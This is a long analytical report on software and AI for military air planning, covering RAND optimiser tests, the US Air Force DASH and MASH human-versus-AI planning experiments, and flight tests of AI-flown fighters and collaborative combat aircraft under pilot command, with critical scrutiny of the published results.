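The sum runs over every pairing of a squadron with a base, and v is the value of that pairing, such as the number of useful sorties the squadron could fly from there. Analysts call this a mixed-integer program because x must be a whole number, while other quantities, such as tonnes of fuel, need not be.

A solver can avoid testing every combination by keeping the best plan found so far and discarding any group of plans that cannot beat it. It also calculates a limit that no plan's score can exceed. The difference between that limit and the best plan's score, called the optimality gap, is the most the staff could still gain by waiting. The learned policies in the air combat studies had no such figure.

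### A test on the daily air attack plan

In a RAND study for the Air Force Research Laboratory, *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) tested an optimiser on a closely related problem, the master air attack plan. The plan assigns aircraft and tankers to a day's missions, and two shifts of planners normally spend 24 hours on it, largely by hand. The test had 20 aircraft of five types and four tankers at eight bases, with 50 possible missions. Walsh and colleagues fixed each aircraft's base in advance, so the test covers mission planning after deployment.

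They compared the optimiser with a simple rule that schedules the most important mission first, then the next, until the aircraft run out.

| Measure | Simple rule | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Small problems (ten missions) solved perfectly, out of 100 | 46 | 100 |
| Full problem, distance from the best possible plan | 17% after 2 seconds | 2% after 10 hours |
| Missions scheduled, out of 50 | 31 | 32 |
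| Missions refuelled per tanker flight | 2.6 | 7.5 |

The optimiser's plan became better than the rule's after ten minutes. Both scheduled about the same number of missions, but the rule would commit many aircraft to one mission that was only slightly more important than several that needed fewer aircraft. The optimiser compared missions with each other and timed neighbouring ones so that one tanker could serve them all.

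Walsh and colleagues also tried a version for days when poor communications would make it hard for aircraft from different bases to coordinate. They added a penalty for mixing bases within one mission. The average number of bases per mission fell from 1.9 to 1.4, while the total value of the plan stayed the same. The first plan had been one of several equally good ones, and the staff could have had one that was easier to fly if they had known to ask for it.

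These measured results compare one program with another, and no human planner took part. The model assumed that every aircraft was available all day and that refuelling took no time. The mission values were notional. The run times come from a single ordinary computer in a study drafted in 2020, so a planner today would probably wait less.

### Where machine learning could help

Machine learning could replace the assumption that every aircraft is available. A program trained on maintenance records could estimate how many of a squadron's fighters will be fit to fly on a given day, and the optimiser could use that number in its constraints. The Pentagon's Joint AI Center made predictive maintenance one of its first two national projects, aiming to send parts and mechanics before they were needed. However, records from a large peacetime base may be a poor guide to breakdowns at a small airstrip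 under attack.

Replanning is another candidate. RAND's *Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, the first volume of the 2021 study, notes that between 20 and 40 per cent of sorties in the 1991 Gulf War changed between conception and execution. Staff cannot wait ten hours for a new plan when a base has just closed. Walsh and colleagues therefore propose giving the simple rule's plan to the optimiser as a starting point (a warm start), so that staff have a usable plan in seconds and a better one later. A neural network could supply the first plan instead, as one already has for an optimiser that sets the output of power plants. Scholl and colleagues recommended a similar division of work for route planning.

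Planners also want a deployment that would work in many possible wars. RAND's *Defining and Evaluating Reliable Options for Overseas Combat Support Basing* looked for a set of storage sites that would serve missions from humanitarian relief to major combat. Software can test a basing plan against thousands of combinations of attacks, bad weather and late ships. This requires simulation but not necessarily machine learning. Machine learning helps when each simulation is slow, because a program trained on the finished runs can estimate the results of the others and point the staff to the worst cases.

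All three uses need data that air forces may not have in usable form. Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020), in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, found that air operations centres planned through meetings and Microsoft Office files, and kept data on physically separate networks for different levels of secrecy. RAND's *Developing a Concept of Operations for Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021) calls tagging and storing data "grunt work" that must come before any machine learning.

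### RAND's suitability score

The 2021 study also offers a way to judge whether a kind of software suits a planning problem before anyone pays for it. An analyst rates the problem from 0 to 4 on ten characteristics, including tempo, complexity, lack of data, incomplete information and operational risk. The analyst also rates the software on eight capabilities, including speed, robustness, explainability and whether an expert can verify that it works as intended. The analyst then compares the two sets of ratings, chooses measures of success, and builds and tests the best candidates.

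A panel of AI experts judged which capabilities matter most for which characteristics, and chose 36 of the 80 possible pairs. The analyst multiplies the two ratings in each chosen pair and adds up the products. On the air attack plan, the optimiser scored 176, the simple rule 199 and the warm-start combination 200. The rule did well because the panel tied speed to three of the plan's characteristics and optimality to only one.

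A learned planner would score 80 on this problem if it had the ratings RAND gave AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. RAND did not score a learned planner on this problem itself. It rated AlphaZero zero for robustness, explainability and verification, and AlphaZero needs enormous amounts of practice data.

RAND did not rate deployment planning either. As a rough illustration, if it had the same ratings as the air attack plan but a tempo of days instead of hours, the optimiser would score 166, the rule 185, the combination 186 and AlphaZero 73. The order would not change, but the rule's lead over the optimiser would narrow because speed would count for less. Other ratings would probably change too. Attacks on bases make outcomes less predictable, so deployment planning needs more robustness, on which the optimiser and the rule each rate only 2 out of 4.

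The scores should be interpreted with caution. The same method gives AlphaZero 33 points for suitability to chess and an older search technique 85, though AlphaZero plays better chess. RAND explains that the method is meant for real-world problems, where an expert must be able to check the answer. A one-point lead for the combination means very little, because one serviceman rated each military process and every qualifying pair counts equally. The large gap between AlphaZero and the others is more informative, and it suggests using machine learning to supply forecasts and first drafts to an optimiser rather than to choose the bases.

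### Other models, fielded tools and contracts

Reich, Kress and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School address the basing decision more directly. They studied 11 Navy transport squadrons at ten bases in the continental United States and Hawaii, using historical records of demand for air cargo. One version of their model assigns aircraft to missions and the other moves aircraft between bases. Fighter planners cannot rely on past demand in the same way, because no record exists of what a Pacific war would require.

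Other optimisation models address related problems. Cullen (2008), in *A Multi-Objective Linear Program Model to Test Hub-and-Spoke Networks*, examined whether the Air Force could deploy through central hubs. *Military aircraft flight and maintenance scheduling with many additional considerations* (2025) presents a model that jointly schedules maintenance and chooses which individual aircraft will fly. Combining the two decisions makes sense at a small base, where an aircraft in the workshop may be the only spare.

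The best-known planning tool used in war is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the US military's transport command used before the 1991 Gulf War. RAND credits it with moving tanks and heavy artillery to Saudi Arabia three weeks faster than would otherwise have been possible. That figure depends on an estimate of how long the move would have taken without the tool, and it concerns heavy equipment rather than squadrons. The Air Force later planned "smart agent decision aids" for its air operations centres in a modernisation programme called AOC 10.2, but it cancelled the programme, and RAND reported in 2021 that the aids had still not arrived.

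Contract announcements are weaker evidence. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems harnesses artificial intelligence for air operations planning* reports a $17 million award from the Air Force Research Laboratory for software that would generate many plans and pick the most robust. A BAE director said the software would cut the time needed to make a series of small changes to a plan from hours to minutes. The company had not yet developed the software, so no test supported his forecast.

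There is little public evidence on whether software places fighters better than the staff would when the enemy is attacking the bases, which is the question that matters most to a wing commander. RAND's test took the bases as given, and the Navy model plans the movement of transport aircraft that are not under fire.

### Risk, consent and reserves

Some of the numbers in a deployment model are matters of judgment, such as how much risk to a base is acceptable. Walsh and colleagues suggest a method that avoids the hidden loss weight of the earlier two-plan example. The analyst gives each mission a risk value, sets a ceiling on the total and finds the most valuable plan beneath it. The analyst then raises the ceiling slightly and solves again, many times, to produce a list of plans in which greater value always comes with greater risk. The commander picks a plan from the list and can see how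 much value a safer one would have given up. For basing, the ceiling could apply to the number of aircraft within range of enemy missiles. The commander still relies on the analyst's risk values and may want to ask where they came from.

Host-nation consent is harder to express as a number. A government may accept tankers but refuse armed fighters, or withdraw its permission when the war starts. RAND's work on air base defence includes political risk as an input to decisions on investing in bases. A planner who thinks consent is 70 per cent likely should solve the problem once with the base and once without it, rather than enter 0.7 of a base, because the runway will be either open or closed. The staff can start on the moves that appear in both plans and delay the others until the government has answered.

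In a planning model that doesn't account for things going wrong, an aircraft held back has no value, so the solver will commit every fighter if doing so adds anything to the plan's total value. A commander who wants four fighters in reserve must impose that as a constraint. The staff can then run the model with and without the constraint and report what the reserve would displace, which might be two minor missions or the escort for a major one.

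Even a plan that respects all these judgments may depend on spare parts or other support resources that the commander has no authority to move. RAND's *Advancing Combat Support to Sustain Agile Combat Employment Concepts* found that centralisation had in some cases put decisions about moving such resources outside the control of the warfighting commands.

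## Air Force experiments comparing human and AI-assisted planners

In April 2025 the US Air Force began running experiments on whether software plans better than an officer does. The RAND and Swiss tests cannot answer that question, because RAND compared its optimiser with a simple rule and the Swiss researchers compared their policies with other policies. The Air Force had held five experiments by July 2026, all in Las Vegas. In each one, battle managers worked on simulated problems for about two weeks alongside programmers who were building tools for them.

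Four of the events were called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), and each dealt with a single decision from the Transformational Model. The other event, MASH, linked three decisions. The tools are microservices, small programs that each do one job and pass on the result.

| Event | Participants | Task | Comparison | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | US and Canadian battle managers; four companies and one military team | Work out what can be done about an aircraft, ship or other entity | People alone, then the same people with tools | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions; similar errors |
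| DASH-2, July 2025 | US battle managers; six companies and one military team | Match a weapon system to a target | People alone against people with tools | Answers in under ten seconds; 30 times as many options; similar accuracy |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | US, Canadian and British operators; six companies and one military team | Generate courses of action | People against software | Under a minute against about 19; 97% valid from the best tool, 48% from people |
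| MASH, May 2026 | US Air Force and Space Force operators; six companies and one military team | All three tasks in sequence | None published in figures | One officer's estimate of five or six taskings in the time of one |
| DASH, July 2026 | US Air Force and Space Force operators; several companies | Position forces and keep them supplied | Runs without tools against runs with them | No figures |

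SIGNAL Media places DASH-2 in September 2025 and DASH-3 in December, but Air Force photographs show DASH-2 under way on 29 July and DASH-3 on 24 September.

### DASH-1: what can be done, and how fast

In the first event, battle managers fought a simulated battle with only their existing tools and training. They then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Each company's software had to recommend actions that followed the rules of engagement, and do so in time to be useful, but the company could display the recommendations however it liked.

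When people worked with the software, their average decision time fell to a seventh of its previous level. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project at the time, told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the software also responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Those two figures are for the software's own output, and the Air Force has not said how many of the extra solutions the battle managers used.

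Because the unassisted run always came first, practice may account for some of the gain. By the second run, the battle managers knew the simulator better and had spent days discussing the problem with programmers. Experimenters usually control for this by having half the crews use the tools first. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed, but it could have exaggerated the tools' benefit.

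Cannon described the software's errors as "on par with human error". If he meant the error rate, the software still made more errors in total because it produced more answers. For example, if people produce ten answers and two are wrong, software with the same error rate and three times as many valid answers produces 30, and someone has to find the six wrong ones.

### DASH-2: the official release and General Claude's account

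The second event involved a slower task. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said a harder request might require a weapon on one aircraft, a different weapon on another, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. He said finding all of these together takes time (cited in Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*).

The programmers watched crews do this by hand and then wrote software to rank the available weapon systems for each target. They tested it in 45-minute simulations while battle managers commented, according to DefenseScoop. One of the airmen said the software also gave reasons for its ranking in most cases.

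The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was on par with human performance.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was more cautious when he spoke to reporters that September. He said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But he also said, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

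Both accounts of quality can be right, because if people also proposed plans that wouldn't work, software with the same accuracy would too. The Department of War reported that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. So roughly three in ten recommendations from at least one tool were invalid when tested, and the higher figure is an estimate for a corrected version.

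### Why the ratios differ

Accounts of DASH-2 differ on whether the software was 16 or 400 times faster than people, and on whether it produced about three times as many options or 30 times as many. Arithmetic explains some of the discrepancy.

| What the ratio compares | Calculation | Software's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deliver a set of options (Claude's figures) | 16 minutes ÷ 8 seconds | 120 times |
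| Number of options in the set (Claude's figures) | 10 ÷ 3 | 3.3 times |
| Options produced per second | 120 × 3.3 | 400 times |
| Speed of recommendations, according to Colonel Ohlund | Not published | 16 times |
| Number of options, according to the official release | Not published | 30 times |

The 400-fold figure comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which divided the number of options each side produced by the time it took. This multiplies the gain in speed by the gain in quantity. It is a fair measure of output, but it doesn't mean that an officer gets a decision 400 times sooner. If an officer needs a minute to read each of the software's ten options, the whole job takes just over ten minutes. A crew takes 16 minutes and already understands the three options it wrote, so the software would be about 1.6 times faster.

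Colonel John Ohlund's figure is harder to reconcile with these times. Sixteen times faster than 16 minutes is one minute, much longer than Claude's eight seconds. If the software took ten seconds, people would have needed less than three minutes at that ratio. Ohlund must have used a different time for the people, the software or both. He gave the ratio in August 2025 as an initial insight, so later analysis may have changed it.

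The 30-fold increase in options might be an average across all seven teams. If people produced three options per problem, as Claude said, 30 times as many would be 90. Two companies produced about 300 each, so for the average to be 90, the other five would have produced only about six each, which is not far from Claude's ten. This is a guess, but all the published counts could be correct even if none of the seven tools produced 30 times as many options as people did.

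The counts also do not measure how different the options were. Three hundred answers to one problem may include twelve that pair the same weapon with different aircraft from one squadron, and a battle manager would regard those twelve as one idea.

### The infrared weapon and the cloud

Claude's example of a bad option was a weapon that relied on an infrared sensor, proposed for use in cloudy weather. Thick cloud can block the heat that infrared sensors detect, but the software had matched the weapon to a target without considering the weather.

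Claude's example involved no invented facts, although The War Zone's headline calls such errors hallucinations. The weapon and the target could both have been correct, but the calculation lacked data on the cloud between them. A programmer can fix that by adding the data and a rule about which sensors cloud affects. It is harder to know which other facts are missing, and Claude said that two weeks was not enough time to build in the checks.

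He also described the errors as subtle. Breaking Defense contrasted them with blunders like sending tanks on air missions, and noted that subtle errors take more expertise to correct. An experienced weapons officer might notice the cloud problem at once, but a junior battle manager handling six requests might not, particularly if the option was at the top of a ranked list with reasons attached.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the acquisition side, suggested limiting AI to narrow uses where operators have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he described a balance between the complexity of the problem, a person's ability to connect the inputs to the outputs, and trust in the model. Matching weapons to targets is among the narrowest tasks in these experiments, and the evaluators caught the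 weather error. A complete course of action contains many such matches, along with tankers, routes and timings, so an error in it is harder to spot.

### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

The third event required complete courses of action. According to the Air Force's call for proposals, listed on the tender site BidNet Direct, the software would take a weapon already matched to a task, work out what supporting actions it needed, and lay out the whole chain of events, including where every participant would end up.

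The operators had an hour to solve problems that went well beyond air operations. Besides the airstrike and the damaged base, they had to gather intelligence on an odd electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The organisers rotated junior and senior operators from the three countries through the event.

People typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of their options viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute and accounted for risk, fuel, timing, force packages and routes. Ohlund told Henley that the best tool's options were valid 97 per cent of the time. He also described the software as "up to 90% faster", although a cut from 19 minutes to one is about 95 per cent.

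Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap in quality. If each option simply passed or failed, the smallest number of options that rounds to 97 per cent is 29, with one failure, and the smallest that rounds to 48 per cent is 21, with ten passes. Even with so few options, a gap that wide would be very unlikely between equally good planners. But this assumes that the options were independent. If the software varied one sound plan 28 times, the evaluators in effect passed a single plan.

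### Is it a fair comparison?

The 97 per cent figure is the score of one tool out of six, while the 48 per cent figure covers all the people. Picking the highest score from a group exaggerates how good that tool is, because the top scorer has usually had some luck. Suppose six equally good tools each produce valid plans 80 per cent of the time, and evaluators judge 20 plans from each. The highest score will average about 91 per cent. Luck of that size can't account for a lead of 49 percentage points, but the Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores, so it is unclear whether the typical tool beat the people, or by how much. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, and the average tool with the average crew.

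Ohlund raised most of the other objections in his interview with Breaking Defense. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. A score of 48 per cent on such problems is weak evidence of how a trained staff would handle something it practises often. The most useful figure for a wing commander would be the score on the damaged-base problem alone, but the Air Force has not given results for individual problems.

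The operators also lacked their usual data. The experiment used unclassified approximations of weapon performance because the real figures are classified and getting new software approved for classified networks can take months. An experienced battle manager normally remembers roughly what a weapon can do, but that knowledge might have been wrong in this experiment, a disadvantage the software did not share.

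Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Ohlund said that the human planners often felt overwhelmed, and forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The developers of the best tool had prepared the material for their program by putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. So people had done part of the work behind the 97 per cent before the timing began.

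That preparation might help people too. If the organisers had given the crews the same prepared data in a searchable table, their score might have risen well above 48 per cent without any AI. Testing this would take few resources and would separate the value of the planning software from the value of the prepared data. The distinction matters in practice because, in a real operation, data about a damaged base will arrive in pieces, some of them wrong, and no developer will have several days to put them in order.

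Ohlund can reasonably reply that war is stressful and unfamiliar, so a test of calm experts on familiar problems would overstate how well people plan in war. A Pacific war would give air battle managers many problems outside their training. The result is decent evidence that software could help a hard-pressed crew with unfamiliar problems, which is a narrower claim than saying it plans better than professionals.

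It's also unclear how good an option had to be to count as valid. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation to build on. She may have been using one of the weaker tools, or a plan may have counted as valid with a fifth of the work still to do. In the second case, the comparison should include the time an officer needs to finish the plan. The Air Force hasn't published the evaluators' criteria or said whether they knew which plans came from software.

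The weather problem from DASH-2 did not get a proper retest. The simulator could not fully represent weather, so people introduced it by hand through "white carding", announcing, for example, that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. Ohlund told Henley that weather wasn't a primary focus, but Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the event, told SIGNAL Media that it was a key one. A white card announcing a closed airfield gives the software a fact it can use immediately. Working out from a forecast that cloud will make a particular sensor ineffective is harder, and that kind of reasoning had failed two months earlier.

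### MASH: three decisions in a row

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 01 MASH* (2026) scheduled MASH for 4 to 15 May 2026. Six companies and the military team built tools for the three functions from the 2025 events and ran them in sequence. Space Force personnel took part as operators for the first time, and four allied nations observed.

The three programs work in the order the Transformational Model sets out. According to Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, each passes on a list of options. For each action the first program recommends, the matching program ranks capabilities, alone or in combination. The last program builds a course of action around each ranked pairing of action and capabilities by adding the support it would need from start to finish.

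Every simulation combined programs from different companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory built an "orchestrator", a program that passes data between the tools and keeps their definitions consistent. For example, if one company's software lists an aircraft's fuel in pounds and another's requires minutes of flight, the orchestrator would have to convert between them. The laboratory also gave the operators the same screen layout regardless of which companies' tools were in use.

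The common layout could make future comparisons fairer, since operators would have less reason to prefer the program with the nicest display. It also means a battle manager may not notice when a weaker tool has replaced a reliable one.

When programs work in sequence, one program's mistake can carry into the next. If each of three programs is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole sequence is right only 73 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent each, the figure is 91 per cent. In the example of the damaged base, if the first program misses that a flight is short of fuel, the second may match the flight to a distant runway and the third may build a plan around it. A later program that checks fuel for itself could catch the mistake, so the real accuracy might be higher than these calculations. MASH was the first of these events at which the Air Force could have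 measured the accuracy of a whole sequence, but it has published no figure.

The best-known result from MASH is one officer's estimate. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in about that time. His estimate carries some weight because he was describing his own professional work, but his team had also had a week of practice, and he did not say whether the later taskings were as hard as the first. He then put the gain at "five or more additional taskings", which would make at least six in total.

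Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in MASH, reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of courses of action during the second week. The programmers sat behind the operators and changed the software as the operators found faults. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but it makes for a poor test, because software adjusted for two weeks to suit one set of scenarios may do worse on the next. When Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop afterwards, the analysis was still under way, and he said only that the early trends resembled those of the previous events.

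Ohlund said that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation but, like any good staff officer, prepares options for the general who does. He wants computers to prepare those options. The general would then choose from options that software had largely written, after a check by an officer who may know little about some of them.

### July 2026: positioning and supplying forces

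The fifth event came closest to addressing where squadrons should go. Its subject was "Posture and Sustain Assets", according to a summary of the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026). The companies' software was to find gaps in what the force had, weigh trade-offs and assess the enemy's possible counter-moves. The laboratory offered each participant up to $36,000 from a budget of about $216,000, enough for six, and tentatively scheduled the event for 13 to 23 July.

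A Space Force officer led the crew, which included Air Force battle managers. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, who by then commanded the host squadron, said the scenarios reflected geography, logistics and rules of engagement that changed during play. The orchestrator ran the competing programs again. The laboratory's software measured each run as it happened, with or without the companies' tools, and showed the results to programmers and operators.

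The Air Force has measurements comparing human and AI-assisted planners, but its official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, doesn't include times, the share of valid plans or the number of trials. Officials mostly discussed how well the two services worked together and how quickly the Air Force could buy the software.

The new subject may also be harder to score. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer and would continue to draw on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. A plan that keeps four fighters in reserve is much harder to mark right or wrong than one that sends fighters to a closed runway, because two experienced commanders could disagree about the reserve and both have good reasons. "Percentage valid" was a reasonable measure for DASH-3, but on questions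 like this it would only filter out the impossible plans.

### The missing data

No technical report on any of the five events appears to be public. The numbers come from press releases, interviews and conference remarks, which leave out how many operators took part, how many options the evaluators judged and how much the results varied between crews. Without these details, nobody outside the project can estimate how much the results might differ if the experiment were repeated.

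The published results also do not directly compare people alone, software alone and the two together. They therefore do not test Frost's claim, reported in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*, that human-machine teams will be able to outperform any person or machine working alone. DASH-1 reported how much faster people became with software, and DASH-3 compared software with people but gave no score for people who used it. If the best tool alone produced valid plans 97 per cent of the time, and officers lowered that to 90 per cent by changing things that were already right, the team would still be far better than people alone but worse than the software. If the officers instead caught the last few bad plans, Frost would be right. The officer's job should be different in these two cases.

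The Air Force has collected workload data but has not published it. According to the Department of War, the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing recorded workload, performance and how the teams worked together in DASH-2. Frost said after the July 2026 event that a well-designed team can free up an operator's cognitive resources. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that workload data supported the event's findings but gives no figures.

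Working faster does not necessarily reduce the officers' workload. If Sochia's team completes six taskings in an hour instead of one, it also has to make six sets of decisions in that hour. The officers could end up fresher or more tired, depending on how much checking each tasking needs. Recording a workload score after each run would help show which.

### How close the tools are to use

Frost said that some operators told her they would love to have the tools "tomorrow", because even a two-week prototype was better than their present method. That method often involves searching for aircraft, weapons and support by hand.

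The evidence that software plans faster than people is strong, because it was much faster in every event that produced a speed figure. The evidence on quality is more mixed. Officials said the software's plans were about as good as people's in the first two events, and that one tool's plans were far better in the third, under conditions that suited it. The Air Force has published no quality scores for later events, although the two in 2026 involved harder tasks.

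The tools aren't ready for operations, as Ohlund acknowledged after DASH-3. Claude said that if the Air Force pursued the idea "for real", the coding would take longer than two weeks. The software must also move from approximate data to classified networks. Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth, who leads integration for the project, told Henley that the Air Force had built its framework with that transfer in mind, but the account of the July event doesn't mention any tool that has been transferred. Real weapons data would change the software's answers and let battle managers use knowledge they couldn't apply in DASH-3. Until the Air Force repeats the comparison under those conditions, a commander won't know how much of the 49-point gap would remain.

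## Flight tests of AI aircraft under a pilot's command

In the staff experiments, other people would have had to carry out any plan an officer accepted, but in uncrewed aircraft, software can start carrying out a plan as soon as the officer accepts it. Suppose a program recommends that a flight of four spread out to cover a gap. If all four aircraft have pilots, the lead gives the order and one of the others may reply that she doesn't have enough fuel. If two are uncrewed, no person checks the plan for those two after the lead accepts it, and they will go unless an engineer has programmed them to check their fuel first.

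Uncrewed aircraft may also change the formation that planning software recommends. The US Air Force calls uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs. Part of their purpose, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), is to take on risk that would otherwise fall to pilots. Planning software therefore needs separate penalties for losing crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Suppose plan A would lose an average of half a crewed fighter, plan B would lose an average of two uncrewed aircraft, and both are equally likely to succeed. The software will rank plan B higher only if its designers set the penalty for losing a crewed fighter at more than four times the penalty for losing an uncrewed aircraft.

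### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme began with the dogfight, a close fight between aircraft in sight of each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* explains that pilots must master dogfighting manoeuvres before they take on missions such as escort. The 2021 paper also describes the programme's simulated contest, which had eight finalists and was open to both machine-learning and rule-based programs.

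The programme's flight tests used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. AI programs flew it 12 times in the first 16 days of December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that its programs fought one-on-one beyond visual range against a simulated enemy, while DARPA's practised dogfighting against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but found some differences from the simulation results.

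In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first test of its kind. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks and head-on passes. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI programs. Defense News (2024) reports that they never had to take over and that there were 21 flights in all.

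Officials did not disclose who won. Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flew, presents the trials as proof that pilots can use this kind of AI safely in a complex fight, not that the AI fights well. The software flew one aircraft and did not coordinate it with any others.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by an Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A work left out: real-world sensors, a contested environment and an uncooperative enemy. It also describes two projects meant to go further. In its AIR programme, DARPA plans to study combat between several aircraft when the software has incomplete information and conditions drift from those it trained on. The Air Force plans to use F-16s in their normal operational configuration as test aircraft in its VENOM project. The paper gives no results for either project.

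### The Gripen E flights

In June 2025, Saab, which builds the Swedish Gripen fighter, and Helsing, a German defence software company, announced that Helsing's program, Centaur, had controlled a Gripen E on three flights between 28 May and 3 June. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in beyond-visual-range exercises and cued the pilot on board to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

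In these flights, the software both flew the aircraft and advised the pilot, but it didn't coordinate several aircraft. The pilot handed over the flying and kept the decision to shoot. This divides authority fairly clearly, but a pilot who hasn't been choosing the manoeuvres may be less able to judge whether it is a good moment to fire. Three flights reported by the companies that sell the product can show little more than that the arrangement works technically.

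### Collaborative combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The first two CCA designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which followed in October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. In an early test of a fighter pilot directing an uncrewed jet, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command a different aircraft, the MQ-20 Avenger, over Nevada on 21 October 2025. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports the test based on the manufacturer's announcement.

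In February 2026, a ground operator directed a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while software from Collins Aerospace flew it, according to Military Times (2026). Both CCAs flew alongside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters did not control them. That changed in early October, when an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to one YFQ-44A. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the aircraft's software carried out the directives through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot set the task and left the flying to software, as the commander policy did in the Swiss simulations.

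On 26 October, CCAs flew in formation and practised beyond-visual-range tactics together. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) identifies the software as Hivemind, made by the American company Shield AI. Shield AI did not disclose how many aircraft flew or which models, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. There could have been as few as two aircraft.

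| Test | What the software did | Aircraft it flew | Who directed or supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2022–2023 | Flew | One | Two pilots on board |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Flew and advised | One | The pilot on board |
| MQ-20, October 2025 | Flew on command | One | An F-22 pilot |
| YFQ-42A, February 2026 | Flew on command | One | A ground operator |
| YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Flew on command | One | An F-22 pilot |
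| CCA formation, October 2026 | Flew and coordinated | Several, number undisclosed | Not disclosed |

Both CCAs have also fired missiles, the YFQ-44A in July 2026 and the YFQ-42A in November. The November shot was at a digital target, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). These firings are evidence that the aircraft can carry and launch a weapon, but they have little bearing on who should direct it.

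### Pilot, battle manager or command centre

In *Cockpit or Command Center?* (2024), three colonels and a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that whether a pilot or a command centre should direct AI aircraft depends on the mission. A pilot can respond quickly to a changing fight, while a command centre sees more of the campaign and can concentrate aircraft where they matter most.

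| Mission | Who CSIS would put in charge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking out enemy fighters or attacking air defences | The fighter pilot | The situation changes suddenly |
| Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | An air defence commander, in a radar aircraft or on the ground | Aircraft must work with ships and ground-based missiles |
| Attacking supply lines | The command centre | Attacks need careful selection and timing |
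| Searching for mobile ground forces | The fighter pilot | Nobody knows exactly where the targets are |
| Supporting troops in contact | A controller on the ground | The ground battle keeps changing |

CSIS based this on a fictional war and had no test data. Its scenario also assumes that both sides can still use space and cyber capabilities to support air operations after 30 days of fighting. A command centre hundreds of miles away needs relays or satellites to reach an aircraft, while a pilot flying a few miles from the aircraft needs only a short-range link. If the long-range links are unreliable, the table's second and third rows look much weaker.

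The main argument against commanding uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit is the pilot's workload. Suppose a pilot needs ten seconds to give an aircraft a directive and check its response, and can spare a quarter of her time for this. If each aircraft needs a new directive every two minutes, she can manage three. If the fight speeds up and each needs one every 30 seconds, she can't keep up with even one. These numbers are invented, but the number of aircraft a pilot can manage will tend to fall just when she needs them most.

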